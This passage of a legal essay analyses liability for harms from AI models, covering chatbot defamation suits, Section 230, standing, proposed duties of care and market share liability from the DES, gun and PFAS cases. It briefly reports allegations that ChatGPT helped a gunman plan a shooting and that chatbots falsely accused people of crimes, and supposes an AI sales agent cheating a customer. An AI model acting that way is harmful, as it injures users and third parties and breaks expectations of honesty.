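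Courts have not resolved whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the trial court declined at an early stage to hold that it was, and the parties later settled. The question has come up again in a federal suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University. A victim's widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and she argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from her claim (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). OpenAI says it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

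### When a chatbot names someone

Claims over false statements about a named person have gone further in court. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck continue a suit alleging that Google's chatbot Bard falsely accused him of sexual assault. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) quotes the judge as seeing "a new frontier for defamation law", but she decided this early stage on ordinary precedents. In May 2026 a Munich court held Google directly liable for false claims in its AI search summaries, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*. Connor reported for Deutsche Welle that Google said it would appeal.

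In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled against a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement, partly because the journalist who received the accusation had not believed it.

None of these claimants has to work out which model was responsible, and the business losses can be traceable too. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, sued Google over a false claim that the state's attorney general had sued the firm. Former customers told the company they had cancelled their contracts after seeing the claim in Google's results, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*.

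A singer impersonated with an AI voice clone can often sue for the misuse of her identity, even if the fake says nothing defamatory. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 extends liability to companies that distribute tools whose main purpose is to make unauthorised copies of people's voices or likenesses. A general-purpose model probably wouldn't fit that description.

### The immunity for online platforms

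The town might also sue the social networks that carried the stories. The networks have a defence in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law under which a website is not liable as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The defence applies whether that person wrote the post by hand or with AI.

AI developers have a weaker claim to Section 230 immunity, since their models generate the content. Reason reports that Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, thinks it does not cover content that a company helped to create. Existing cases give this view some support. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* recounts a federal appeals court ruling that the housing site Roommates.com lost its immunity by making users fill in a drop-down menu about protected characteristics. A model that writes a whole article contributes much more to the content than a menu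 does. The same piece, whose author's firm represents Starbuck, points out that no court has explicitly extended the immunity to generative AI output. Character.AI did not raise the immunity as a defence in the litigation that Fortune (2025) covered.

The question was still open in August 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026). In one case, a federal court in California let a platform that used generative AI to moderate posts keep its immunity. In two others, the same court found that a platform might lose its immunity by using AI to improve advertisements, depending on the facts. A developer could argue that it only followed a user's instructions, and that argument is stronger when the user supplied the false claim than when the model invented it.

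Courts have also narrowed the protection for platforms. In April 2026 the highest court of Massachusetts rejected Meta's Section 230 defence in the state's suit over Instagram's design, as Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* reports. In August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, dismissed Meta's attempt to appeal similar rulings immediately (*People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, 2026). Masnick and Beadon's site Techdirt objected that Section 230 was valuable mainly because it ended bad cases before a company had paid for years of litigation.

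But in April the same appeals court had rejected an attempt to get around the immunity, internetcases reported, in a suit by two members of Myanmar's persecuted Rohingya minority over Facebook's algorithms. Claims about what other people posted therefore remain difficult. The town can easily find out which networks carried the stories, but Section 230 protects those companies best. The developers have less protection, but the town doesn't know which of them to sue.

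Governments can avoid some of these limits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026.

### Standing in federal court

A claimant in a US federal court must also have standing, which requires a concrete injury that is fairly traceable to the defendant and that the court can remedy. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked the 8,185 members of a class action as possible terrorists or criminals. The Supreme Court allowed damages claims over those false alerts only for the 1,853 members whose reports the agency had sent to other businesses. It held that the others had no concrete injury because nobody had read the false statements about them.

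The Supreme Court's decision in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how hard it is to trace an injury when information flows through many channels. Two states and five social media users sued dozens of federal officials, alleging that the officials had pressured platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. A lower court had reasoned that the government ran a pressure campaign and the platforms removed posts, so the government was partly responsible for the removals. The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning by six votes to three and required a more specific showing. The claimants had to show that a particular official had pressured a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform restricted a particular claimant's posts on that topic.

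Most of the claimants could not show that government officials had caused the platforms to restrict their posts. One doctor complained about restrictions on Twitter and LinkedIn, but his evidence concerned Facebook, and nothing in the record showed that the White House had ever contacted LinkedIn. Louisiana complained about a post by one of its legislators without saying when Facebook had acted against it. The platforms had begun removing similar posts before the officials got involved, so they might have done the same anyway. The claimants also argued that they had lost the chance to hear other people. The Court found this too broad, since it would let any user sue over anyone else's censorship.

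A resident of the flooded town would similarly have to show that one developer's model produced a particular story, and that this story led her to stay at home. Showing that AI companies in general had spread false stories in the town would not be enough.

*Murthy* is an imperfect precedent for a damages claim. The claimants wanted an order against future pressure, so they had to show a risk of further harm. They also needed evidence at that stage of the case, whereas plausible allegations can be enough at the start of a suit. But the Supreme Court added that if they had been seeking compensation, tracing their past injuries "would be the whole ball game". In *Hardwick v. 3M* (2023), a federal appeals court applied the traceability requirement to chemicals whose source could not be traced. State courts set their own rules on standing.

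The translators might do better on this point. Lost income is a concrete injury, and clients will predictably choose a cheaper service. If a client names the model that replaced a translator, the translator may well have standing to sue its developer. She would still lose, because the developer had done her no legal wrong.

### Whether a wider duty of care would help

Ramakrishnan thinks the existing rules on economic and emotional injury leave some victims of AI without a remedy they deserve. Suppose a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that cheats a customer. A human seller who did this would be liable for fraud, but the AI agent is not a legal person and the developer did not intend to deceive anyone, so a fraud claim fails. An ordinary negligence claim also fails, because the customer's loss is purely economic.

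He proposes that developers should have a duty to take reasonable care not to release AI agents that do what would be an intentional civil wrong or a crime if a human did it. His best argument is that the developer made the agent and its tendency to misbehave. New York's highest court has already allowed a claim against an investment bank that should have known an employee might commit fraud, even though the loss was purely economic. If a bank must supervise an employee it hired, it seems reasonable to expect some care from a company that built the agent.

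He deliberately keeps the duty narrow. A general duty not to cause economic loss would cover far too much, and even a duty not to help others commit fraud could make a programming teacher liable if a student became a scammer. A general duty to avoid emotional distress could make developers liable for retiring a model that users had grown attached to.

The proposal would not help the translators, because a human translator who takes clients by charging less commits no wrong. Its main version would also do little for the town, since people used the models as tools to write the stories. It would fit better if an AI agent had invented and spread the stories on its own. But Ramakrishnan also suggests an alternative that would require developers to guard against economic or emotional injury from models that violate clear safety expectations, including the expectations of third parties. People might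 reasonably expect a model to refuse to write fake polling notices. Under this alternative, the town hall could perhaps claim the cost of its corrections if it could show whose model wrote the notices.

Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, are more confident in existing law. They argue that conventional principles, or slightly modified ones, can resolve many of the problems AI raises. For example, courts can decide whether a company behaved reasonably or whether a product's design was defective without understanding a model's inner workings. This is persuasive for self-driving cars and chatbots, the early cases they discuss, where the claimant usually knows whose product was involved. But a court could not determine which of several models wrote a story by looking inside a model, and doing so would not make competition unlawful.

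They want different rules for different harms, including rules made by legislatures. Their view does not require a remedy for every loss, and Ramakrishnan reads them as accepting that some harms should bring no liability. Lost work from ordinary competition would be an obvious candidate. By contrast, the woman who sued the DES makers in *Sindell* had developed a malignant tumour, which any court would recognise as an injury. Her difficulty was that she could not name the company that had made the pills.

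## How market share liability worked in the DES drug cases

British researchers invented DES in 1937 but never patented it. American companies first sold the drug for conditions such as menopausal symptoms, and in 1947 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began approving it to prevent miscarriage. By 1952 the FDA no longer considered DES a new drug, so any company could make it without applying for approval. Some 200 or 300 companies had sold it by 1971, according to the Supreme Court of Washington's *Martin v. Abbott Laboratories* (1984). Only a few had run their own experiments on its use in pregnancy, and none of those had tested it on pregnant animals. No company warned doctors that it might harm the children of women who took it while pregnant.

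In 1971 doctors published a study linking DES to a cancer of the vagina and cervix in young women whose mothers had taken it while pregnant. The FDA then made the companies label the drug as unsuitable for preventing miscarriage. In *Sindell*, the Supreme Court of California cited estimates that between 1.5 and 3 million pregnant women had taken it. Few of their daughters developed the cancer (the dissenting judge cited figures of 0.1% to 0.4%), but many more had abnormal growths that can precede it, which doctors had to check twice a year.

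Rita Martin, the claimant in the Washington case, was born in October 1962 after her mother had taken DES for about five months. Doctors found her cancer in January 1980, when she was 17. By then, none of her mother, the doctor and the pharmacist could remember which company had made the pills, and her mother could establish only the dose. Every company used the same chemical formula, some supplied their competitors, and pharmacists filled prescriptions with whatever they had in stock. Many of the records had disappeared, and some of the companies no longer existed.

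### Why the older rules did not fit

Alternative liability, the two hunters' rule, failed in most DES cases because too many of the possible makers were not defendants. Michigan's highest court let a group of DES claimants rely on the rule, but those claimants said they had sued every known maker whose product could have reached them.

Claimants also argued that the companies had acted in concert. People who carry out a wrongful plan together are each liable for all the harm, so if two drivers race on a public road and one hits somebody, the other can be liable too. The DES companies had relied on each other's tests and copied each other's marketing. The Supreme Court of California rejected this argument because companies in every industry do the same, and if copying were enough, almost any manufacturer would be liable for its whole industry's defective products. The companies did work together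 in 1940, when they pooled their clinical data on DES, but the FDA had asked them to, and they were not yet seeking approval for use in pregnancy.

Some claimants alleged that DES companies had conspired to deceive the FDA about the drug's safety. *Write This Down* (Page, 2019), an article proposing a model statute on market share liability, explains that this claim failed because many companies began selling DES only after the FDA had approved it, and nobody could prove that the earlier sellers had agreed to deceive anyone.

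The closest precedent was a theory of industry-wide liability from *Hall v. E. I. Du Pont de Nemours & Co.* (1972), a case about blasting caps, small devices that set off explosives. Thirteen children had been hurt in 12 explosions, which often destroyed evidence of who had made the cap. They sued a trade association and its six manufacturers, which made up nearly the whole American industry. All six had left warnings off individual caps and delegated some safety work to the association, so the federal court in New York reasoned that they might have controlled the risk jointly. If the children could show that one of the six had probably made the caps, each company would have to disprove causation.

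The *Hall* court warned, however, that a rule that is fair to five or ten producers might be unreasonable for countless small ones. The California judges took that warning seriously because at least 200 companies had made DES. Those companies also had not delegated safety to a trade association, and the FDA controlled much of how they tested and labelled the drug. *Hall* was also a weak precedent because the court later split up the case and sent the claims to other courts. The manufacturers won, for unrelated reasons, in the cases whose outcomes the California court knew.

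### California's rule

In *Sindell*, the court used the defendants' combined share of sales, rather than their number, to estimate the chance that one of them had made the pills the claimant's mother took. The claimant said that Eli Lilly and five or six other companies had made 90% of the DES sold for pregnancy. If so, there was a 90% chance that one of them had made her mother's pills.

Under market share liability, the claimant must prove that DES injured her and that its makers were at fault, and she must sue companies that together had a "substantial share" of the market. Each company can then avoid liability by proving that it could not have made the pills that injured her, a defence called exculpation. One company had already done this by showing that it did not make DES until after the claimant was born. Each remaining company pays a share of the damages equal to its share of sales.

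The judges did not say how large a substantial share had to be. Naomi Sheiner, the law student whose 1978 article inspired the rule, had suggested 75% to 80%. In *Murphy v. E. R. Squibb & Sons, Inc.* (1985), the only manufacturer before the Supreme Court of California had 10% of the national market. The claimant said it was the second-largest seller in the country, but the court held that its share was too small because there was a 90% chance that another company had made the pills.

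*Sindell* also left open whether liability was several or joint and several. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the Supreme Court of California unanimously chose several liability. The judges reasoned that making a small company pay the whole judgment would defeat the purpose of tying payments to market share. They also did not allow claimants to use market share to prove fraud, because fraud depends on what a particular company knew and intended, which sales figures don't show.

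After *Brown*, the "substantial share" requirement seems to achieve little. A company with 10% of the market pays 10% of the damages whether the other defendants hold 5% or 85%. The court said the requirement makes it less unjust to shift the burden of proof, but it does not change the chance that a particular company made the pills. The Supreme Court of Washington dropped the requirement for that reason.

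### Washington, Wisconsin and New York

In Washington, a claimant can sue a single company. She must prove that it sold the type of DES her mother took, such as pills of the same dose or colour. The company can avoid liability by proving that it did not sell that type, or did not sell DES in the relevant area or at the relevant time. The court presumes that the remaining companies had equal market shares adding up to 100%. A company that proves its actual share pays that share instead, as a Washington court later confirmed in *George v. Parke-Davis*.

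If four companies remain, each starts with a 25% share. If one proves that its share was only 10%, the other three rise to 30% each and the claimant still recovers everything. If all four prove their shares and these add up to 70%, she recovers 70%. The rule gives companies a strong reason to keep sales records, but a small company can pay too much because its records are gone. The Washington court had rejected California's rule because it might inflate companies' shares, even though Washington's own rule can do the same. *Brown* later ruled out such inflation in California.

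In *Collins v. Eli Lilly Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin thought market shares would be too hard to prove, so it made each company liable for the risk it had created and treated its market share as only one piece of evidence. A claimant could sue one company and recover all her damages from it. That company could bring in others, and the jury would then divide the damages by comparing their fault, so two companies with equal sales could pay different amounts if one had been more careless. A company could avoid liability by proving that it had not sold DES at the relevant time or in the relevant area.

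New York faced far more cases. Its legislature had given people one year to bring DES claims that were too late under the old time limits, and the courts expected about 800 such claims. In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co.* (1989), the New York Court of Appeals called Wisconsin's approach the most refined but thought it unworkable on this scale, because every jury would have to compare scores of companies afresh. The court instead measured market shares across a single national market. It based liability on the risk that each company had created for the public at large, so a company that had sold DES for use in pregnancy could not escape liability by proving that it had not made a particular claimant's pills.

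| State | Market | Can a company escape by proving it did not make the pills? | Type of liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Left to trial courts, which settled on a national market | Yes | Several |
| Washington | As local as the evidence allows | Yes | Each pays its share, but companies that cannot prove theirs may cover a gap |
| Wisconsin | No fixed market; sales are evidence of risk | Yes | A sole defendant pays everything; otherwise the jury divides the damages |
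| New York | National | No, if it sold DES for pregnancy | Several |

### When a company cannot pay

Suppose three companies had 50%, 30% and 20% of the market, a claimant has lost $1 million, and the smallest company is insolvent. Under several liability, she collects $500,000 from the largest company and $300,000 from the second largest, and bears the remaining $200,000 herself.

Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full $1 million from either solvent company. If the company with 30% pays, it can ask the largest to contribute. If they divide the missing $200,000 in proportion to their market shares, the largest pays $625,000 and the other $375,000, each a quarter more than its own share. If the largest company also cannot be made to pay, the one with 30% pays the whole $1 million.

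The claimant in *Brown* proposed, as a compromise, that the court raise each company's share just enough to cover the gap. Here the two solvent companies would owe $625,000 and $375,000 from the start. The Supreme Court of California agreed that this was fairer than joint liability but rejected it because the companies would pay for pills that others had made.

If a court measures responsibility by sales, several liability seems to me the more consistent choice, but it can leave claimants with very little compensation.

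 If the companies within a court's reach had made only 40% of a product, she would recover only 40% of her loss.

### Local and national markets

Using a local market instead of a national one can lead to the wrong result, even though it sounds more accurate because it includes only the companies that could have supplied the claimant's mother. In Page's example, two companies supply two pharmacies. Company A provides 90% of the DES at Pharmacy A and 10% at Pharmacy B, and Company B provides the rest. Each pharmacy has one customer whose daughter develops cancer, and the two daughters sue for the same amount.

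Pharmacy A's records show that Company A supplied 90% of its DES. Pharmacy B has burned down, so Company A cannot prove that it supplied only 10% of the DES there, and the court presumes that each company supplied half. Company A therefore pays 90% of one loss and 50% of the other. If the losses are equal, it pays 70% of the total damages, although it was responsible for only 50%. If the court instead used a national market consisting of these two pharmacies, Company A would pay the correct 50%.

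The error in this example comes from the missing records, so the example is a weaker argument against using local markets than it appears. If both pharmacies had kept their records, Company A would have paid 90% of one loss and 10% of the other, which is half the total. If Pharmacy A had burned down instead, Company A would have paid 50% and 10%, or 30% of the total. Over hundreds of pharmacies, these errors would partly cancel out unless the missing records tended to benefit the same companies.

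The better argument for a national market is practical. California's courts tried smaller areas and spent years in litigation before settling on national figures. Once lawyers compile a table of each company's national share by year, courts can use it in every case, including those of women whose mothers took the drug in another state. The drawback is that a court ignores good local evidence. A daughter whose mother used Pharmacy A has a 90% chance of having been harmed by Company A, but Company A's national share is only 50%.

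### Why paying by share can match the harm

Suppose 1,000 daughters each lost $100,000 and none can identify who made the pills her mother took. A company with 30% of sales injured about 300 of them and did about $30 million of harm. Under the ordinary test it pays nothing, because each daughter can show only a 30% chance that it made the pills. The same is true of any company with less than half the market. If a court accepted statistics as proof, a company with 60% of sales would owe damages to all 1,000 daughters, paying $100 million for about $60 million of harm.

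Under market share liability, the company with 30% pays $30,000 to each of the 1,000 daughters, or $30 million in total. In general, if N people each lose an amount L, a company with share *s* pays each of them *s*L, for a total of *s*NL. This roughly equals the harm it did, because it injured about *s*N people who lost L each. Sheiner made the same point with a company that had sold one-fifth of all DES. It would pay all the damages in a fifth of the cases if everyone could identify the maker, and a fifth of the damages in all of them if nobody could.

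The economist Steven Shavell and the law professor David Rosenberg developed the wider argument for proportional liability in the 1980s. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent that harm whenever prevention costs less. If $5 million of testing would reveal the danger of DES, a company facing $30 million in damages should do the tests, but one that expects to pay nothing saves $5 million by skipping them.

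This incentive is weaker for harms that take decades to appear, because the managers may have retired and the company may no longer exist by the time claims are filed. The courts adopted the rule years after companies had stopped selling DES for pregnancy, so it could influence only how companies treated later products.

The California and Washington courts also reasoned that a careless company should bear the cost rather than an innocent victim, and that companies could insure against it or pass it on in their prices. Justice Frank Richardson, dissenting in *Sindell*, objected that being able to afford a payment does not make a company responsible for an injury. He was right about that, but the argument for matching payments to harm does not depend on the company being rich.

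### Paying someone the company never harmed

Even if a company's total payments match the harm it caused, most of the payments go to people it did not injure. A company with 10% of the market pays 10% of each woman's damages, although nine in ten of those women took another company's pills. Richardson thought this abandoned the basic requirement of proving causation.

Missouri's highest court rejected market share liability in *Zafft v. Eli Lilly & Co.* (1984). Page reports that the court insisted on "some nexus between wrongdoing and injury" and worried that the new liability would discourage drug research. Iowa's highest court thought such a change was a job for the legislature. Many legal theorists would agree with the Missouri judges because they see tort law as corrective justice, in which someone who wrongfully injures another person has a duty to repair that person's loss. On this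 view, a careless company that owes money to somebody should have to pay a particular claimant only if that claimant is the one it owes.

The claimants in *Sindell* replied that a company that had not injured one of them had injured another, so the only problem was working out which company had injured which woman. In the example of the 1,000 daughters, the company owes $30 million to 300 women, but the ordinary rule lets it keep the money because nobody can find out which 300. If the company pays each of the 1,000 women 30% of her loss, some of the money goes to the wrong people, but if it pays nothing, all 300 go without the compensation they deserve. I think this is a strong reply for companies that certainly injured someone in the group.

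 It is weaker for a tiny company that may have sold too few pills to injure anyone.

The reply also fails to justify New York's rule. Suppose the company with 30% of sales made a pill so distinctive that every customer remembers it. The 300 daughters injured by it can identify the company and recover their full $30 million. The other 700 know that their mothers took something else. In California the company would owe them nothing, but in New York it would owe them 30% of their losses, or $21 million, bringing its total payment to $51 million for $30 million of harm.

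The New York Court of Appeals refused to let a company escape liability merely because its pill was easier to identify, calling that a "windfall." But a distinctive pill also lets the people the company did injure sue it for their full damages, so the company could owe those as well as a share of the damages for injuries it did not cause. An AI developer that marked its output while its rivals did not would face the same problem under New York's rule.

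The judges accepted that payments under their rule would not match the harm each company had done in New York, but they defended the rule on the ground that every company had been culpable in selling the drug. Judge Milton Mollen, dissenting in part, would have released companies that could prove they had not made the pills in question and held the rest jointly and severally liable. The majority answered that a small company could then owe the full damages in every case because its pills had no distinctive appearance. That is a good objection to joint liability, but a court can reject joint liability and still let companies clear themselves this way, as California's does.

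Richardson also pointed out that market share liability can treat a claimant better because she lacks evidence. In the example of the three companies, a woman who knows that the insolvent one made her mother's pills gets nothing, while a woman who doesn't know who made them gets $800,000. This gives claimants a reason to hide what they know, so Page would require them to show that they made a genuine effort to identify the maker.

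### What the argument assumes

Payments match harm only if the product caused the losses that the companies pay for. DES claimants could show this because strong evidence linked the drug to their illnesses. For the translators, a court would first have to exclude the losses that AI did not cause.

The products must also be equally dangerous. Each DES pill of a given dose contained the same drug, so a company with twice the sales created about twice the risk. Where products differ, sales are a poor measure of risk unless the court adjusts for the difference. As with the two hunters, everyone who pays must also have done something wrong. In *Garcia v. Joseph Vince Co.* (1978), a fencer was injured by a defective sabre, which someone then mixed with other sabres, so he could not show which of two manufacturers had made it. He lost against both because only one of them had made a defective sabre.

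Finally, a company's payments match the harm it caused only over many claims. If half of the 1,000 daughters never sue, the company with 30% of the market pays $15 million for $30 million of harm. It also pays too little if half of the daughters live in states that reject the rule, as Missouri did.

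## Where American courts extended market share liability and where they refused

Since *Sindell*, claimants have tried to use market share liability for vaccines, asbestos, breast implants, cigarettes, guns, corn syrup and automated phone calls, and they have nearly always lost. Two surveys by defence lawyers list the attempts state by state. Bexis (2010), a blogger who had helped to defeat the rule in New Jersey, wrote the first, and Reed Smith's *The Continuing Demise of Market Share Liability* brings the list up to 2026. Both are openly hostile to the rule, but they cite the decisions they count.

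Most courts that refused to extend market share liability did so because the new product lacked some feature of DES. The few decisions that extended it may matter more for AI, because those courts applied it to products that were not identical.

### Clotting factor and lead pigment

An army hospital in Hawaii gave a man with haemophilia injections of Factor VIII, a protein that helps blood clot. In 1986 he tested positive for HIV, and he blamed injections from 1983 or 1984. He sued the four companies that he said had supplied the hospital, but he could not show which had made the contaminated doses.

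In *Smith v. Cutter Biological, Inc* (1991), the manufacturers of Factor VIII argued before the Supreme Court of Hawaii that their product differed from DES because every DES pill was dangerous, whereas a dose of Factor VIII was dangerous only if a donor had HIV. The majority was unconvinced because the patient was complaining about how the companies had screened donors and what they had failed to tell patients. The judges also thought four manufacturers would be far easier to deal with than the hundreds in the DES cases. They chose several rather than joint liability. A federal appeals court later applied the ruling using national sales, according to LexPlug's *Doe v. Cutter Biological, Inc*.

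A dissent in *Smith v. Cutter Biological, Inc.* objected that the precedents required an interchangeable, untraceable product. Page also thinks the majority never explained why an identical product was unnecessary. He suggests the majority may have relied instead on the companies' similar carelessness, since they may all have screened donors in much the same way.

Sales are then a fair measure only if the companies were equally careless. Suppose two companies each treat 100,000 patients, and the first infects 100 of them while the second, which screens donors badly, infects 300. Their market shares are equal, so each pays for 200 infections, twice the number the more careful company caused. An AI developer with better safeguards than its rivals would also overpay, since a model's danger depends partly on what its developer did to prevent misuse.

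Bexis found that a federal court in Florida accepted market share liability for blood products in 1991, but courts applying the law of Idaho, Illinois, Louisiana, Massachusetts and Texas refused it.

Wisconsin's Supreme Court went further in *Thomas v. Mallett* (2005). It let a boy with lead poisoning sue the makers of white lead carbonate, a pigment in old house paint, although paint companies had used it in different concentrations. Bexis complained that the court had abandoned the requirement that the product be interchangeable. Wisconsin could drop that requirement more easily than other states because its DES rule already let juries weigh the companies' fault as well as their sales.

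The state's legislature responded with a statute that rejected *Thomas* by name. A claimant must now show that the products were chemically and physically identical and had no distinctive label, and must sue companies that together held at least 80% of the market. She must also sue within 25 years of the last sale. Page points out that this time limit would have barred some of the DES daughters' claims. In *Gibson v. American Cyanamid* (2014), a federal appeals court refused to apply the statute retroactively, so the statute did not end the older lead claims.

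### Why most courts refused

Many of the refusals came in asbestos cases. Manufacturers put asbestos into insulation, brake pads and many other products, in different percentages, so a company's sales are a poor measure of the danger it created. Courts in New York and Pennsylvania rejected lead paint claims for a similar reason, and a New York court rejected claims over breast implants because their designs, materials and warnings varied.

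Sometimes the products share a formula but only one batch is defective. In *Moreno v. American Home Products* (2010), a New Jersey appeal that Bexis describes, a man blamed a brain tumour on a polio vaccine he had received more than 30 years before he sued. No record of the manufacturer survived. The court refused market share liability because he alleged that one company had contaminated one batch, and the other companies' vaccine was harmless. A claim that a single developer had released a faulty update would have the same weakness.

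In *DaSilva v. American Tobacco* (1997), a New York court rejected market share liability for cigarettes, reasoning that smokers should be able to say which brands they had smoked. A chatbot user is in a similar position, but the residents of the flooded town read the stories without seeing which model produced them.

Courts are also reluctant to apply market share liability when identifying evidence has been lost. New York's highest court refused to apply it for a claimant who had lost the truck tyre rim that injured him, because any claimant can lose a product. The same reasoning could count against someone who deletes a conversation with a chatbot and then cannot identify the chatbot.

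In *Shackil v. Lederle* (1989), the Supreme Court of New Jersey refused to apply market share liability to a childhood vaccine. The court thought that collective liability would discourage companies from making vaccines and researching new ones, and Congress had already created a remedy that did not require families to identify the manufacturer. A federal court in California had allowed a market share claim over a vaccine in 1987, but Bexis knew of no other court that had.

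The concern about deterrence is strongest for vaccines because they also protect people who never buy them, and the manufacturer earns nothing from that protection. To make the same argument, AI developers would have to show a comparable public benefit. They could not use the court's other reason, the existence of a federal remedy, because there is no equivalent for people harmed by false content.

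Some courts rejected market share liability even in DES cases because they thought the change was too large for a court to make. In *Mulcahy v. Eli Lilly* (1986), the Iowa Supreme Court called the rule "social engineering" that belonged to the legislature. In *Smith v. Eli Lilly* (1990), the Illinois Supreme Court stressed the burden on the courts and doubted that anyone could find reliable figures for every manufacturer.

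Legislatures have since shown little interest in making the change. Ohio and Georgia passed statutes that forbid market share liability against manufacturers, and an Alabama statute has the same effect by requiring claimants to identify the product that hurt them. Page, who wants states to adopt market share liability by statute, found only one law that allows it, Wisconsin's, under the narrow conditions above.

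### Guns that other people misused

*Hamilton v. Beretta Corp* (2001), a New York Court of Appeals case against handgun makers, resembles the town's claim more closely than any of the drug cases do, because the companies only supplied the tools that other people used to commit crimes.

In *Hamilton v. Accu-Tek* (1999), Judge Weinstein let claimants rely on market share against gun manufacturers because investigators had recovered only one of the guns used in the shootings. One claimant, Stephen Fox, was left permanently disabled when a friend shot him. Nobody found the gun, but evidence suggested that the friend had bought it from the boot of a car. Fox, his mother and relatives of people killed in other shootings argued that manufacturers had sold guns so carelessly that they created an underground market. The 25 companies at trial supplied most of the American market, according to the trial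 court's ruling.

The jury found 15 of the companies negligent but awarded damages against only three, and only to Fox and his mother, whose losses came to $4 million. The three companies held 0.23%, 6.03% and 6.80% of the national market, so together they owed about $522,000, or 13% of the loss.

A federal appeals court then asked New York's highest court whether state law allowed this. The state court said no, mainly because the manufacturers owed the claimants no duty. Companies generally don't have to control what strangers do, and a gun could pass through a wholesaler, a shop, several lawful owners and a thief before anyone used it in a crime. The claimants also hadn't shown that different sales practices would have prevented their injuries, or how much carelessly sold guns added to the general danger from guns.

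The court also rejected market share liability, though it did not need to. One reason was that guns are not identical and investigators can often tell which company made one. The judges gave more weight to differences in how the companies marketed their guns, which meant that a company might have contributed more or less to the illegal trade than its sales suggested. For example, a company with 6% of the market might have supplied 1% or 20% of the guns used in crimes.

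The judges also found an error in the damages. Weinstein had put the extra risk from negligent marketing at 33% but calculated the award as if it were 100%. The court said damages should reflect only the extra risk, even if the claimants had been right about everything else. This would have cut the award from $522,000 to about $172,000, a little over 4% of the loss.

The same calculation applies to AI. If a loss is *L*, the attributable fraction is *a* and a company's share is *s*, the company owes *a* × *s* × *L*. Suppose the town hall spent $500,000 on corrections, 40% of the false stories would not have existed without AI, and one developer's model wrote 10% of the AI stories. That developer owes 0.4 × 0.1 × $500,000, or $20,000, assuming the cost is proportional to the number of stories.

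Some AI developers have a weaker argument than the gun makers had that they owed no duty. When the police traced a crime gun, the federal agency in charge did not tell the manufacturer why it was asking or what it found. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can see what customers ask for and can close an account. The New York judges said that a manufacturer might have a duty not to supply particular distributors if it knew, or had reason to know, that they were regularly selling large numbers of guns into the illegal market. Logs showing that a developer knew which accounts were producing fake news and kept serving them would be similar evidence.

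That evidence would still have to identify the offenders. In 1998, 1.2% of gun dealers accounted for over 57% of the crime guns traced to current dealers, but the judges noted that some of those dealers might simply have sold a lot of guns. A developer could make the same argument about its busiest customers. A company that publishes an open-weight model is more like the gun makers, because it usually can't track the model once people download it.

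### Chemicals in nearly everyone's blood

Kevin Hardwick, a former firefighter, had used foams containing PFAS, a family of synthetic chemicals widely used since the 1950s. Tests found five PFAS compounds in his blood, and most Americans have traces of these chemicals in theirs. Hardwick did not know which companies had made his foams or whether the foams contained those five compounds. Midpage's case summary, *Kevin Hardwick v. 3M Co*, says he sued ten companies but rarely alleged anything about a particular one.

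The trial court let him represent about 11.8 million people. According to MGM Law's *Recent Sixth Circuit Decision May Define the Landscape of PFAS Litigation*, the class covered anyone subject to Ohio law whose blood contained 0.05 parts per trillion of PFOA and at least 0.05 parts per trillion of any other PFAS.

In *Kevin Hardwick v. 3M Co* (2023), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit ordered the trial court to dismiss the case because Hardwick lacked standing, so it did not rule on market share liability. Goldberg Segalla's *Seldom is so ambitious a case filed on so slight a basis* explains that he had to allege facts suggesting that each company had "likely caused" at least one of the five compounds to enter his blood. Accusing the ten companies as a group was not enough, and neither was alleging that they made "PFAS", because that term covers thousands of compounds. Nevada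 Law TV's *6th Circuit Dismisses 'Forever Chemicals' Suit Against 3M, DuPont* quotes the judge citing an estimate of 5,000 to 10,000.

Hardwick's lawyers asked the full court to reconsider. Their *Petition for Panel Rehearing* (2023) described ten people putting the same poison into a town's well. It argued that the victims should be able to sue all ten, even if nobody can tell whose poison hurt whom. Under the court's approach they could not, and adding more poisoners would make a lawsuit even less likely to succeed.

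The objection about numbers is a good one, but the well analogy assumes that everyone used the same poison, and Hardwick had not alleged a link between any of the ten companies and any of the five compounds. A claimant who could say which companies made a given compound, and how it reached her, would have a much better case.

For the flooded town, an allegation that ten companies make "generative AI" would fail in the same way. But a resident might have a stronger case using statistics. Suppose one model wrote 10% of the false stories in circulation and she read 30 of them at random. The chance that none came from that model is 0.9 to the 30th power, or about 4%, so the chance that she read at least one of its stories is about 96%, which is far better than "likely".

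She would still have to connect what she read to her injury. If a single story about the polling places kept her at home, there is only a 10% chance that this model wrote it. If all 30 stories together confused her, the model probably contributed, but she might have been just as confused without it.

### Food and PFAS cases since 2025

A federal court in Pennsylvania dealt with that second difficulty in *Martinez v. Kraft Heinz* (2026). The claimant blamed his illness on ultra-processed food. Inside Class Actions' *Federal Court Dismisses Ultra-Processed Food Addiction Lawsuit* (2026) says he accused eleven companies of making the food addictive with techniques like the tobacco industry's. His proposed new complaint ran to 437 pages and named 179 products he had eaten between 2009 and 2021.

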